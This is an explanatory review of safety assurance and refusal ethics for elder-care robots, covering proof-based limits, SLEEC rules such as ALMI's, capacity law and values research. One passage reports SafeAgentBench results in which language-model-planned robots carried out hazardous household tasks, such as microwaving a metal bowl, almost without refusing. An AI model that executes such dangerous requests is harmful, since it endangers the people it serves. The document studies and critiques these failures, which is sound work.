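| Breakaway part | Mechanical tests | The force passes through that part |
| Force cut-off | Tests of the sensor and brakes | The sensor reads correctly and the arm yields or stops in time |
| Penalty or cost limit in training | Statistics from trials | The home resembles the training conditions |
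| Learned force veto | Statistics from trials | Predictions hold for this person, and some acceptable movement exists |
| Control barrier function | Proof about a model | Distance or force readings stay within the assumed error, and the person within the assumed speed |
| Reachability analysis | Proof about a model | The system detects everyone nearby, nobody exceeds the assumed speed, and the brakes work as modelled |

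Both proofs still depend on the robot detecting the person, and trials cannot rule out rare events. Even if none of the 168 dressing trials with moving arms had caused an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.8% at 95% confidence, or about 13 injuries a year for someone dressed twice a day.

Engineers can combine proof and testing by measuring how often a proof's assumption fails. If the distance error exceeds its bound once in 10,000 hours of use, the barrier's guarantee lapses about that often, and a breakaway part or a weak motor can limit the harm then. This estimate is more useful in an assurance case than either "proved safe" or "no injuries in our trials". It still requires thousands of hours of sensor data from homes, but that is easier to collect than thousands of hours of contact with frail people. A learned component that performs the safety function itself may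 also need outside approval under machinery law.

### Dangerous requests carried out gently

Filters for force and distance do not take a movement's purpose into account, so they can miss dangers such as a robot putting a metal bowl into a microwave with nobody nearby. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin et al., 2024) tested whether robots planned by language models recognise such dangers, using 750 simulated household tasks, many of them hazardous. No system refused more than 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions, and changing the language model did not notably improve the results.

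*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) compared people's judgements with those of models given written rules of conduct. With the best set of rules, which a model had generated, the models agreed with people in 84.3% of cases. This figure and the earlier one are not comparable, because judging a described situation is easier than noticing a danger while planning a task. Language models have improved greatly since both studies, so a developer would have to repeat the tests with the model the robot uses.

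A robot with a high score could still harm older users, because many requests are dangerous only for a particular person. Bread is safe for most people but can choke someone who has trouble swallowing. Grapefruit juice is harmless unless the person takes one of several common medicines, such as simvastatin. A benchmark without medical details cannot test for these dangers, and a robot can avoid them only if it has the relevant information about the person.

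### What learning and verification each contributed

Learned control lets robots do some contact tasks that handwritten control could handle only in narrow conditions, such as putting sleeves on arms that bend and move, and feeding people meals that were not specially arranged for a robot. Verification can bound some of the consequences, such as whether the robot's arm is still moving when a person reaches it, without requiring anyone to understand how the learned policy works, though it has not added a comparable range of new abilities.

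Learned control and formal proof are easiest to combine where the learned part has few options. In *FEAST*, a language model turns spoken requests into changes to the robot's settings. It can choose only values within set ranges, and it can add only a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat. The settings for picking up food are three speeds, a choice of whether to ask first, and a waiting time from 5 to 100 seconds. If the waiting time is set in whole seconds, there are 576 combinations, few enough for engineers to check every one. The team selected the ranges carefully and tested the permitted retreats, but did not check every combination.

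Checking that settings are within their permitted range can miss changes the user did not intend. In the home study, a user asked to end each sip with a button, and the language model applied the change to the fork and the cloth as well. Every new setting was within range, so the check allowed them all. The user found the mistake by asking the robot questions and corrected it with a more detailed request.

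The same gap is far more serious with medicines. Suppose a robot picks up the husband's tablet by mistake, approaches the woman slowly and puts it in her hand with a force of 1 N. It has satisfied every limit in the table above. A model checker could prove that the robot hands over a tablet only after the recognition software has matched it to her prescription, but whether she gets the right tablet would still depend on that software. If it were wrong once in 1,000 tablets and she took four a day, she would get a wrong one about three times in two years.

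A barcode on each dose would provide a second check. If it also failed once in 1,000 times, and independently of the camera, both would fail at the same time only about once in 700 years. The two checks would not fail independently if the pharmacy had mislabelled the packet and the camera read the same label. Limits on force, speed or distance could not catch that error, but a pharmacist or relative could by comparing the packet with the prescription.

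## Deciding what the robot does when the person refuses

A robot that has found the right tablet for the right person still needs a response if she says she won't take it. Refusals can be very different from one another, as four cases show:

- A woman refuses her blood pressure tablet.
- A woman falls in the hallway and tells the robot, "Don't call anyone."
- A man who is unsteady on his feet wants to walk back to his room without the robot.
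- A woman asks the robot to open the curtains while she is undressed.

In the curtain case it may be the robot that refuses, because its rules put her privacy ahead of her request.

### A refusal, a doubtful refusal and silence

The woman in the hallway may understand what she is refusing. Perhaps nothing hurts, she has slipped before, and she doesn't want the neighbours to see an ambulance. Or she may have hit her head and believe that her late husband is coming to help her up. If she says nothing, she may be unconscious, or she may be deaf and not have heard the question.

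ALMI's first set of rules used a single true-or-false value to record whether the person assents. Assent means that she expresses agreement at the moment of action, which may fall short of legally valid consent. The value is false in all three situations, although she needs something different in each.

Software can detect, with some errors, whether a person answered, but whether they understood is much harder to detect. Someone who speaks fluently may be confused, while someone who lost most of their speech in a stroke may fully understand what they are refusing. For now, a human has to judge the person's capacity to decide, and the robot needs a rule for what to do until a human is available.

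### What the law says about refusing

Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, weigh it, or communicate a choice. An unwise choice alone does not show that she lacks capacity. Before concluding that she can't decide, others must take all practicable steps to help her, which for a robot includes not asking its question over a loud television.

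The courts protected unwise choices before the Act. In 1993 the High Court upheld the refusal of a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia to have his gangrenous foot amputated, because he understood what the doctors had told him. A woman who skips a blood pressure tablet because it makes her dizzy has a much stronger case for having her refusal respected.

If the person lacks capacity, an attorney they appointed for health and welfare or a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection can decide for them. If there is neither, a carer who reasonably believes the person lacks capacity may act in their best interests, taking their wishes into account. The attorney's power begins only when the person lacks capacity, so a daughter who holds it can't overrule her mother's refusal while her mother has capacity.

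The Act has stricter conditions for restraint, which includes restricting someone's movement even if they don't resist. A robot that parks in the doorway to keep the unsteady man from walking alone may therefore be restraining him. A carer could justify this only if they reasonably believed that the man lacked capacity and that the restraint was necessary to prevent harm to him, and if it was in proportion to the risk. A robot cannot hold such beliefs, so the people who set its rules would probably have to answer for what it did.

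Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must support them in using it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that people should get support to make their own decisions instead of having others decide for them. If nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee says decisions should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than her best interests.

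The two tests can give different answers for a woman with advanced dementia who has hated hospitals all her life. The answers rarely differ if she is lying silent on the floor, since very few people would want a robot to leave them there.

### Arguments for overriding and for deferring

In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey consider robots that step in when an older person is about to do something dangerous. The case for letting them do so goes roughly as follows:

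1. An older person may start something that could injure her badly, such as climbing on a chair.
2. A robot beside her could prevent the injury.
3. Without that protection she might have to move into a care home, where she would have less freedom.
4. Stopping her now and then therefore leaves her freer overall.

Sharkey and Sharkey warn of a slide towards authoritarian robotics. If the robot may keep her off a chair, similar reasoning could justify keeping her indoors on an icy day. The conclusion is also weak because the freedom at stake is hers, and while she has capacity somebody can ask her whether she wants to make that trade.

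Tom Sorell and Heather Draper reach the opposite conclusion in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), which concerns frail people who have capacity, especially those living alone. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* lists the six values in their framework: autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. They give autonomy priority over the other five. Their argument can be put like this:

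1. Adults with capacity may take risks with their own health in their own homes.
2. Old age and frailty do not take this right away.
3. A robot that enforced safety against her will would treat her as if they did.
4. The robot should therefore defer to her.

A person's refusal can also affect other people. If a woman refuses help and lies on the floor all night, her daughter finds her in the morning. When Draper and Sorell put such conflicts to older people and carers in several countries, participants agreed that autonomy should come first, except where safety was at risk. That exception covers most of the refusals that trouble a robot's designers.

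Writing on the dignity of risk adds a different reason to defer. Robert Perske introduced the phrase in 1972, in an article about people with intellectual disabilities:

1. Ordinary life involves risk, and people grow and keep their abilities by taking it.
2. Removing all risk from someone's life takes away those chances and implies that she can't cope.
3. Overprotection therefore does harm of its own, even when it prevents injuries.

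The dignity of risk applies to the man who wants to walk unaided, since people who stop walking lose strength and become more likely to fall. But it covers only risks that the person knows about and chooses, so a manufacturer can't invoke it when its robot runs over someone's foot.

The arguments for deferring to the person are convincing when she competently refuses tablets or help with walking. A phone call after a fall is a harder case, because the call doesn't force treatment on her. A paramedic who arrives must still respect a competent refusal, so the call passes the decision to someone who can judge her capacity. But if she finds out that the robot calls for help even when she tells it not to, she may unplug it, and then it can't help her when she is unconscious.

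### What people in a Swiss nursing home wanted

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* concerns a robot that would remind residents about therapy and walk them there and back. The researchers interviewed and held group discussions with 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

Every group wanted the robot to eventually accept a resident's refusal of therapy, but every group except the residents wanted it to try to motivate the resident first. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and doubted whether a robot could sense when a second attempt is worthwhile. Therapists also wanted the robot to alert them to a refusal so that they could step in.

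The groups disagreed more about residents who want to go back to their rooms alone. One resident was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. A caregiver objected that safety has to come first, because some residents can't assess the danger and staff may not be able to find them afterwards. The researchers propose that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify the staff.

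This is a sensible compromise in a building with staff on duty. At home, the person who gets the message may be half an hour away, and the unsteady man will have reached his room or fallen by then. A man who doesn't want the robot's company may also not want it to report on him. The study recommends asking residents before sharing information about their condition, which is hard to combine with automatic messages about refusals.

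The study shows that people who refuse and their carers may disagree about how insistent a robot should be. It included only five residents from one home, so it can't show what older people in general want.

### A simulated medicine refusal

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a resident who snoozes a medication reminder, then acknowledges it but doesn't take the tablet. The robot can alert a care worker, record the missed dose for staff to read later, or remind her again. The researchers gave four versions of the robot different "characters" by changing the weights for autonomy, wellbeing and avoiding risk. An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience gave opinions on example cases, and the robot could use those opinions to depart from its fixed rules.

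| Medicine and earlier missed doses | Autonomy first, cautious | Autonomy first, accepts risk | Moderate | Wellbeing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none missed | Keeps reminding | Records after two more reminders | Records after two more reminders | Reminds again, then alerts |
| Painkiller, two missed | Keeps reminding | Records after one more reminder | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
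| Blood pressure tablet, none missed | Reminds again, then alerts | Reminds again, then alerts | Reminds again, then alerts | Alerts at once |
| Blood pressure tablet, two missed | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
| Insulin, none or two missed | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

The cautious robot that puts autonomy first is the most irritating of the four. It rates recording the missed painkiller as too risky and alerting someone as too intrusive, so it nags until the resident gives in. A designer who turns up a setting called "autonomy" could end up with this behaviour.

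For autonomy, the robot scores obeying the resident at 1, recording a missed dose at 0.5, alerting a care worker at −0.7 and physically restraining her at −1. Each further reminder lowers the score by another 0.1, so the seventh is as bad as an alert. Restraint scores only slightly worse than alerting a care worker, although the law treats the two completely differently. None of the robots in the simulation restrained anyone, but a robot with arms would need restraint ruled out altogether, not just given a low score.

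Two ethicists rated the four robots in six cases on a scale from 1 to 5. Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, a 2 for the moderate robot when it repeatedly reminded the person about the painkiller. The ethicists had to take each robot's character into account, so a high rating may mean only that the robot acted in character. When the person refused the painkiller but had missed no doses, the moderate robot recorded the refusal and got two 4s. The robot that alerted a care worker got a 4 and a 3.

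Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately simplified the scenario and do not intend the system for real use. The simulated resident never says no or gives a reason, and the robot has no information about her capacity. In a home, a woman who leaves her tablet because it makes her dizzy needs a different response from one who has forgotten what it is for.

### ALMI's three rules

ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) adds software for perception, speech and planning to the TIAGo robot. While the user cooks pasta, the robot brings the ingredients and gives reminders, such as when to put the pasta into the boiling water. It can also call emergency support after a fall or a fire.

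Calinescu and colleagues use ALMI to show how to turn broad principles into SLEEC rules, which have the form "when X, do Y, unless Z". They begin with a principle such as respect for autonomy and look for something the robot can check that stands in for it. Here they chose whether the user assents. These are the first three rules, in plain English:

| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
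| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception |
| R3 | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes |

R1 sets no limit on "later", so a robot that puts off the lunch reminder until bedtime still obeys R1. This matters for a user who forgets to eat.

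### A fall, a refusal and a fire

R2 and R3 are each reasonable on their own. Suppose the woman falls at 10:00 and tells the robot not to call anyone, and then the pasta pan sets off the smoke alarm.

| Time | Event | Under R3 | Under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | She falls and refuses a call | No call until 10:04 | Nothing required |
| 10:01 | The smoke alarm sounds | No call until 10:04 | Call by 10:03 |
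| 10:03 | The deadline for the fire arrives | Calling breaks the rule | Not calling breaks the rule |

A model checker finds this conflict by comparing the rules in pairs. Suppose the person refuses at 10:00, which starts a four-minute bar, and the robot's deadline is two minutes after an alarm. If the alarm sounds before 10:02, the robot cannot obey both rules. If it sounds at 10:03, the robot can wait until the bar ends at 10:04 and still meet the 10:05 deadline, although nobody would want it to wait during a fire.

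Calinescu and colleagues give the length of the bar as four minutes in their table of rules but three in their explanation of the conflict. With a three-minute bar, the rules would conflict only if an alarm sounded in the first minute.

The proposed solution shortens the bar to one minute, which gives the robot time to call after the bar ends and before the fire deadline. This works if the refusal comes before the alarm. But suppose the alarm sounds at 10:00, the robot hasn't called yet, and the woman falls and refuses help at 10:01:30. The bar now lasts until 10:02:30 and the fire deadline is 10:02, so the robot again can't obey both rules. It avoids this only if it calls as soon as the alarm sounds.

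An explicit exception to the bar while a smoke alarm is sounding would be safer. Timing is one reason for this, but a better one is that her refusal covers only risks to herself, such as bruises, and a fire also endangers the neighbours.

### The person who cannot answer

R3, which was meant to protect autonomy, has a worse fault. An unconscious woman can't assent, so the robot records that she doesn't, and the rule forbids it to call emergency services. A second tool, which examines the rules as a whole, found that under R3 the robot could never make that call for an unresponsive person on the floor.

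Calinescu and colleagues therefore add a new measure, whether the user is responsive. The robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use learned perception to check for a response. Together with the shorter bar, this gives a revised rule, R3′:

| The person on the floor | Under R3 | Under R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Answers and refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
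| Does not answer | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The last row is an improvement, but it depends on how accurately the robot detects her answers. If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, it may register that she is responsive and has not agreed.

The middle row is less satisfactory, because the refusal binds the robot for only one minute. After that, R3′ neither forbids nor requires a call. A robot would obey the rule if it rang an ambulance after 61 seconds, while she was still saying no, or if it sat beside her all night and never rang anyone. Shortening the bar, which the paper presents as a technical fix, solved a timing problem with the smoke alarm but also cut the protection of her refusal to a quarter of what it was.

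R3′ also doesn't allow for doubtful mental capacity. The woman who expects her late husband answers and doesn't agree, so the rule applies to her just as it would to someone with a clear head.

The fault could also return when engineers build the robot. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that ALMI would use to enforce R3′, which prevents the call unless the person assents or something with higher priority happens, such as a smoke alarm. Taken literally, this would again block the call for an unconscious woman. Engineers therefore have to check the revised rule and also check that the finished guardrail follows it.

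### A robot that finishes its task first

Good rules don't help if the robot's design can't keep to them. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it switches to an emergency. A checker compared a model of this design with R3 and produced a run that breaks the rule:

1. The robot is fetching ingredients when the person falls.
2. Three minutes pass before it abandons the errand.
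3. Two more minutes pass.
4. The person agrees to a call, and the robot makes it.

The call comes after five minutes instead of four, so she waits too long even though she didn't refuse anything. Testers could easily miss this fault if they only staged falls while the robot was idle. The remedy is to let a fall interrupt any errand that isn't critical, although a robot carrying boiling water would have to put the pan down first.

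### Enforcing the rules on a working robot

Engineers can also have separate software enforce the rules while the robot is operating. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Their software reads the current conditions, works out which response the rules require and tells the robot to carry it out.

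In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, the software selected the expected response every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which is fast enough for any of ALMI's deadlines. The tests simulated what the robot perceived, so they show that the software applies the rules correctly but not that it would recognise a refusal. The team also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, but that prototype does not yet enforce the time limits that ALMI's emergency rules depend on.

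The rule they demonstrated has graded responses. When the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

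This is a good way to handle a refusal, because the robot encourages the patient once and then asks instead of repeating itself. However, the order of the exceptions can cause a problem, because in this software an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. A patient who has completed every repetition and now has knee pain doesn't meet the first exception, so the rule requires the robot to show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that the robot's ordinary software, rather than these rules, should deal with severe physical problems.

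In the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, by contrast, the outermost exception that is true takes priority, whether or not the earlier ones apply. The nurse would get an alert about the knee. The same English sentence can therefore lead to different robot behaviour, so an assessor needs to know which reading the software uses.

### Curtains, clothes and distress

The curtain case is the standard example in research on SLEEC rules. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, take it from earlier work on nursing homes and translate it into logic. With shorter names, it has three parts:

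- asks ∧ dressed → open
- asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain why
- asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

The translation removes an ambiguity. "Open the curtains unless she is undressed" specifies what the robot does when she is dressed but, strictly read, not what it does when she is undressed. The words "in which case" introduce the missing instruction.

The rule's logic is clear, but it is hard to defend in a private home. The privacy is the woman's own, and she can give it up if she is competent. Under this rule, the robot opens the curtains if she becomes highly distressed but not if she calmly asks again. It would be better for the robot to tell her that she is undressed and open the curtains if she confirms the request. If there is reason to doubt her capacity, it could offer to bring a dressing gown first.

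"Dressed" and "highly distressed" are also matters of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) gives each a score between 0 and 1. In its example, a user sets 0.8 as her threshold for being dressed. A shirt scores 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so she counts as dressed in both (0.9) but not in trousers alone. A nightgown scores 0.8, which just meets the threshold. The scores are personal, so another user could decide that a nightgown isn't enough.

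The robot estimates distress as a graded score from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and treats a score above 0.6 as high. In the worked example the score is 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user. At 0.59 it would keep them closed, because the decision still depends on a single cutoff.

Vital signs are also poor evidence of what someone feels. An infection can raise temperature, heart rate and blood pressure in a calm older woman, and the system would class her as highly distressed. Some heart medicines keep the pulse low even when someone is frightened. The robot would also need to look at her to work out what she is wearing, which is itself an intrusion. Assadi and Inverardi give a worked example but no test with users.

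### What a checker cannot settle

Checking ALMI showed that two rules conflict, that one rule makes the robot abandon an unconscious person, and that one design responds too late. It could not determine how long the robot should respect a refusal, because people have to decide that by ranking autonomy against safety.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the ranking. Suppose someone judges that leaving a serious injury without help is 50 times as bad as making one unwanted call, and let p be the chance that a refusal hides such an injury. The robot should then call if:

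50 × p > 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1/51, or about 2%

The chance may well be higher than that after a fall at 85, so the robot would overrule most refusals. If the injury counts as only five times as bad, the threshold rises to about 17%, and the robot would defer much more often. Someone who regards a competent refusal as a right would reject the calculation, because no number of prevented injuries would justify ignoring it.

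The answer also depends on who does the ranking. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and medical staff judged two dilemmas. The two groups reached similar decisions about an older person who ignores a robot's medication reminders, but they disagreed about what should happen when the person asks a camera that monitors the bathroom for falls to stop. Medical staff were more concerned about dignity and respecting the request at once, while caregivers saw the observation as part of their duty.

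De Sanctis and colleagues usefully mark which principles each of their rules serves and which it sacrifices. They mark autonomy and dignity as sacrificed by their rule for a patient who asks for food between meals. Unless the patient's blood sugar is low, the robot explains why they can't eat now. This may be acceptable in a rehabilitation programme that the patient has joined, but a competent woman with diabetes can have a biscuit in her own kitchen. The four academic experts who reviewed the rules all worked in computing, and the panel needed someone like her to make that obvious.

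The literature doesn't rank the values that conflict when a person refuses. Leineweber and colleagues list the ethical hazards and opportunities in the publications they reviewed but don't weigh them against each other, and they include conflicts between groups of people among the unsettled questions. Calinescu and colleagues call for methods that help people agree on an order of values for a particular robot. They also cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. A robot therefore needs a default for refusals that nobody foresaw, and the best default is usually to hand the decision to a person.

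### Policies that could work

Advance instructions let the person do the ranking herself while she is well. She might tell the robot to ring her neighbour before an ambulance if she can speak, and to ring an ambulance if she can't. A later refusal replaces the instruction if she has capacity when she makes it. If her capacity is in doubt, the instruction is good evidence of what she wants. In England and Wales, an advance decision is legally binding only as a refusal of treatment, and it must meet extra conditions if it covers life-sustaining treatment. An instruction about phone calls is therefore not binding, so it makes sense to discuss it with the family and review it every few months.

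Graded prompts suit people who forget. *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pepper robot designed to start with a spoken reminder, then add gestures, and finally lead the person to the medicine and explain each step. Twelve healthy adults found a pill bottle in about 30 seconds with full guidance, compared with 92 seconds when they searched on their own with spoken hints available. They always did the guided search second, so practice may explain part of the difference. Nobody in the test refused. More guidance helps someone who can't find her tablets, but it only pressures someone who has decided not to take them. After a clear refusal, the robot should explain the consequence once, offer to arrange a call with the person's pharmacist, and stop.

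A human contact can judge whether the person has the mental capacity to refuse help, which the robot can't do. This works only if someone answers, and the person cares who is called. "Don't call anyone" may mean "don't call an ambulance" or "don't tell my son", so the robot can ask who it may contact.

**Adjustable settings** allow for differences between people. Of the 32 people who tried all three of You and Zhou's medication systems, 17 ranked automatic recording with an undo button first, 12 preferred to confirm each dose and three preferred full automation. Several of the older people they interviewed wanted full automation because poor memory, weak eyesight or a hand tremor made every confirmation a chore. The researchers suggest automating routine actions that can do little harm, offering undo for routine actions with serious consequences, and asking first when an action is both rare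 and serious. De Sanctis and colleagues' rules can be changed for each user without changing the rest of the robot's software, so it is important to control who can change them. A son could overrule his mother by quietly switching her robot from "ask first" to "always call", perhaps without any legal authority.

| Policy | Competent refusal | Capacity in doubt | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance instructions | Her present decision comes first | Good evidence of her wishes | Tell the robot whom to call |
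| Graded prompts | One explanation, then stop | Simpler questions may help her decide | Useful only for a few seconds, in case she didn't hear |
| Human contact | Only with her agreement | Essential | Essential |
| Adjustable settings | Let her choose how far the robot may persist | Someone with authority may need to review them | Should include a call by default |

These policies work best together. For a fall, an older woman and her doctor could agree on a sequence like this one, with times that suit her:

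1. The robot asks at once whether she is hurt and whether it should ring someone.
2. If she doesn't answer within a minute, it calls emergency services.
3. If she answers but seems confused, it rings the contact she chose.
4. If she clearly refuses, it stays nearby and asks again every ten minutes.
5. If she is still on the floor after half an hour, it rings her contact, provided she agreed to this beforehand.

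Unlike R3′, this sequence specifies what the robot does after the first minute. If she does not agree to the last step, the robot keeps asking every ten minutes and calls for help if she stops answering.
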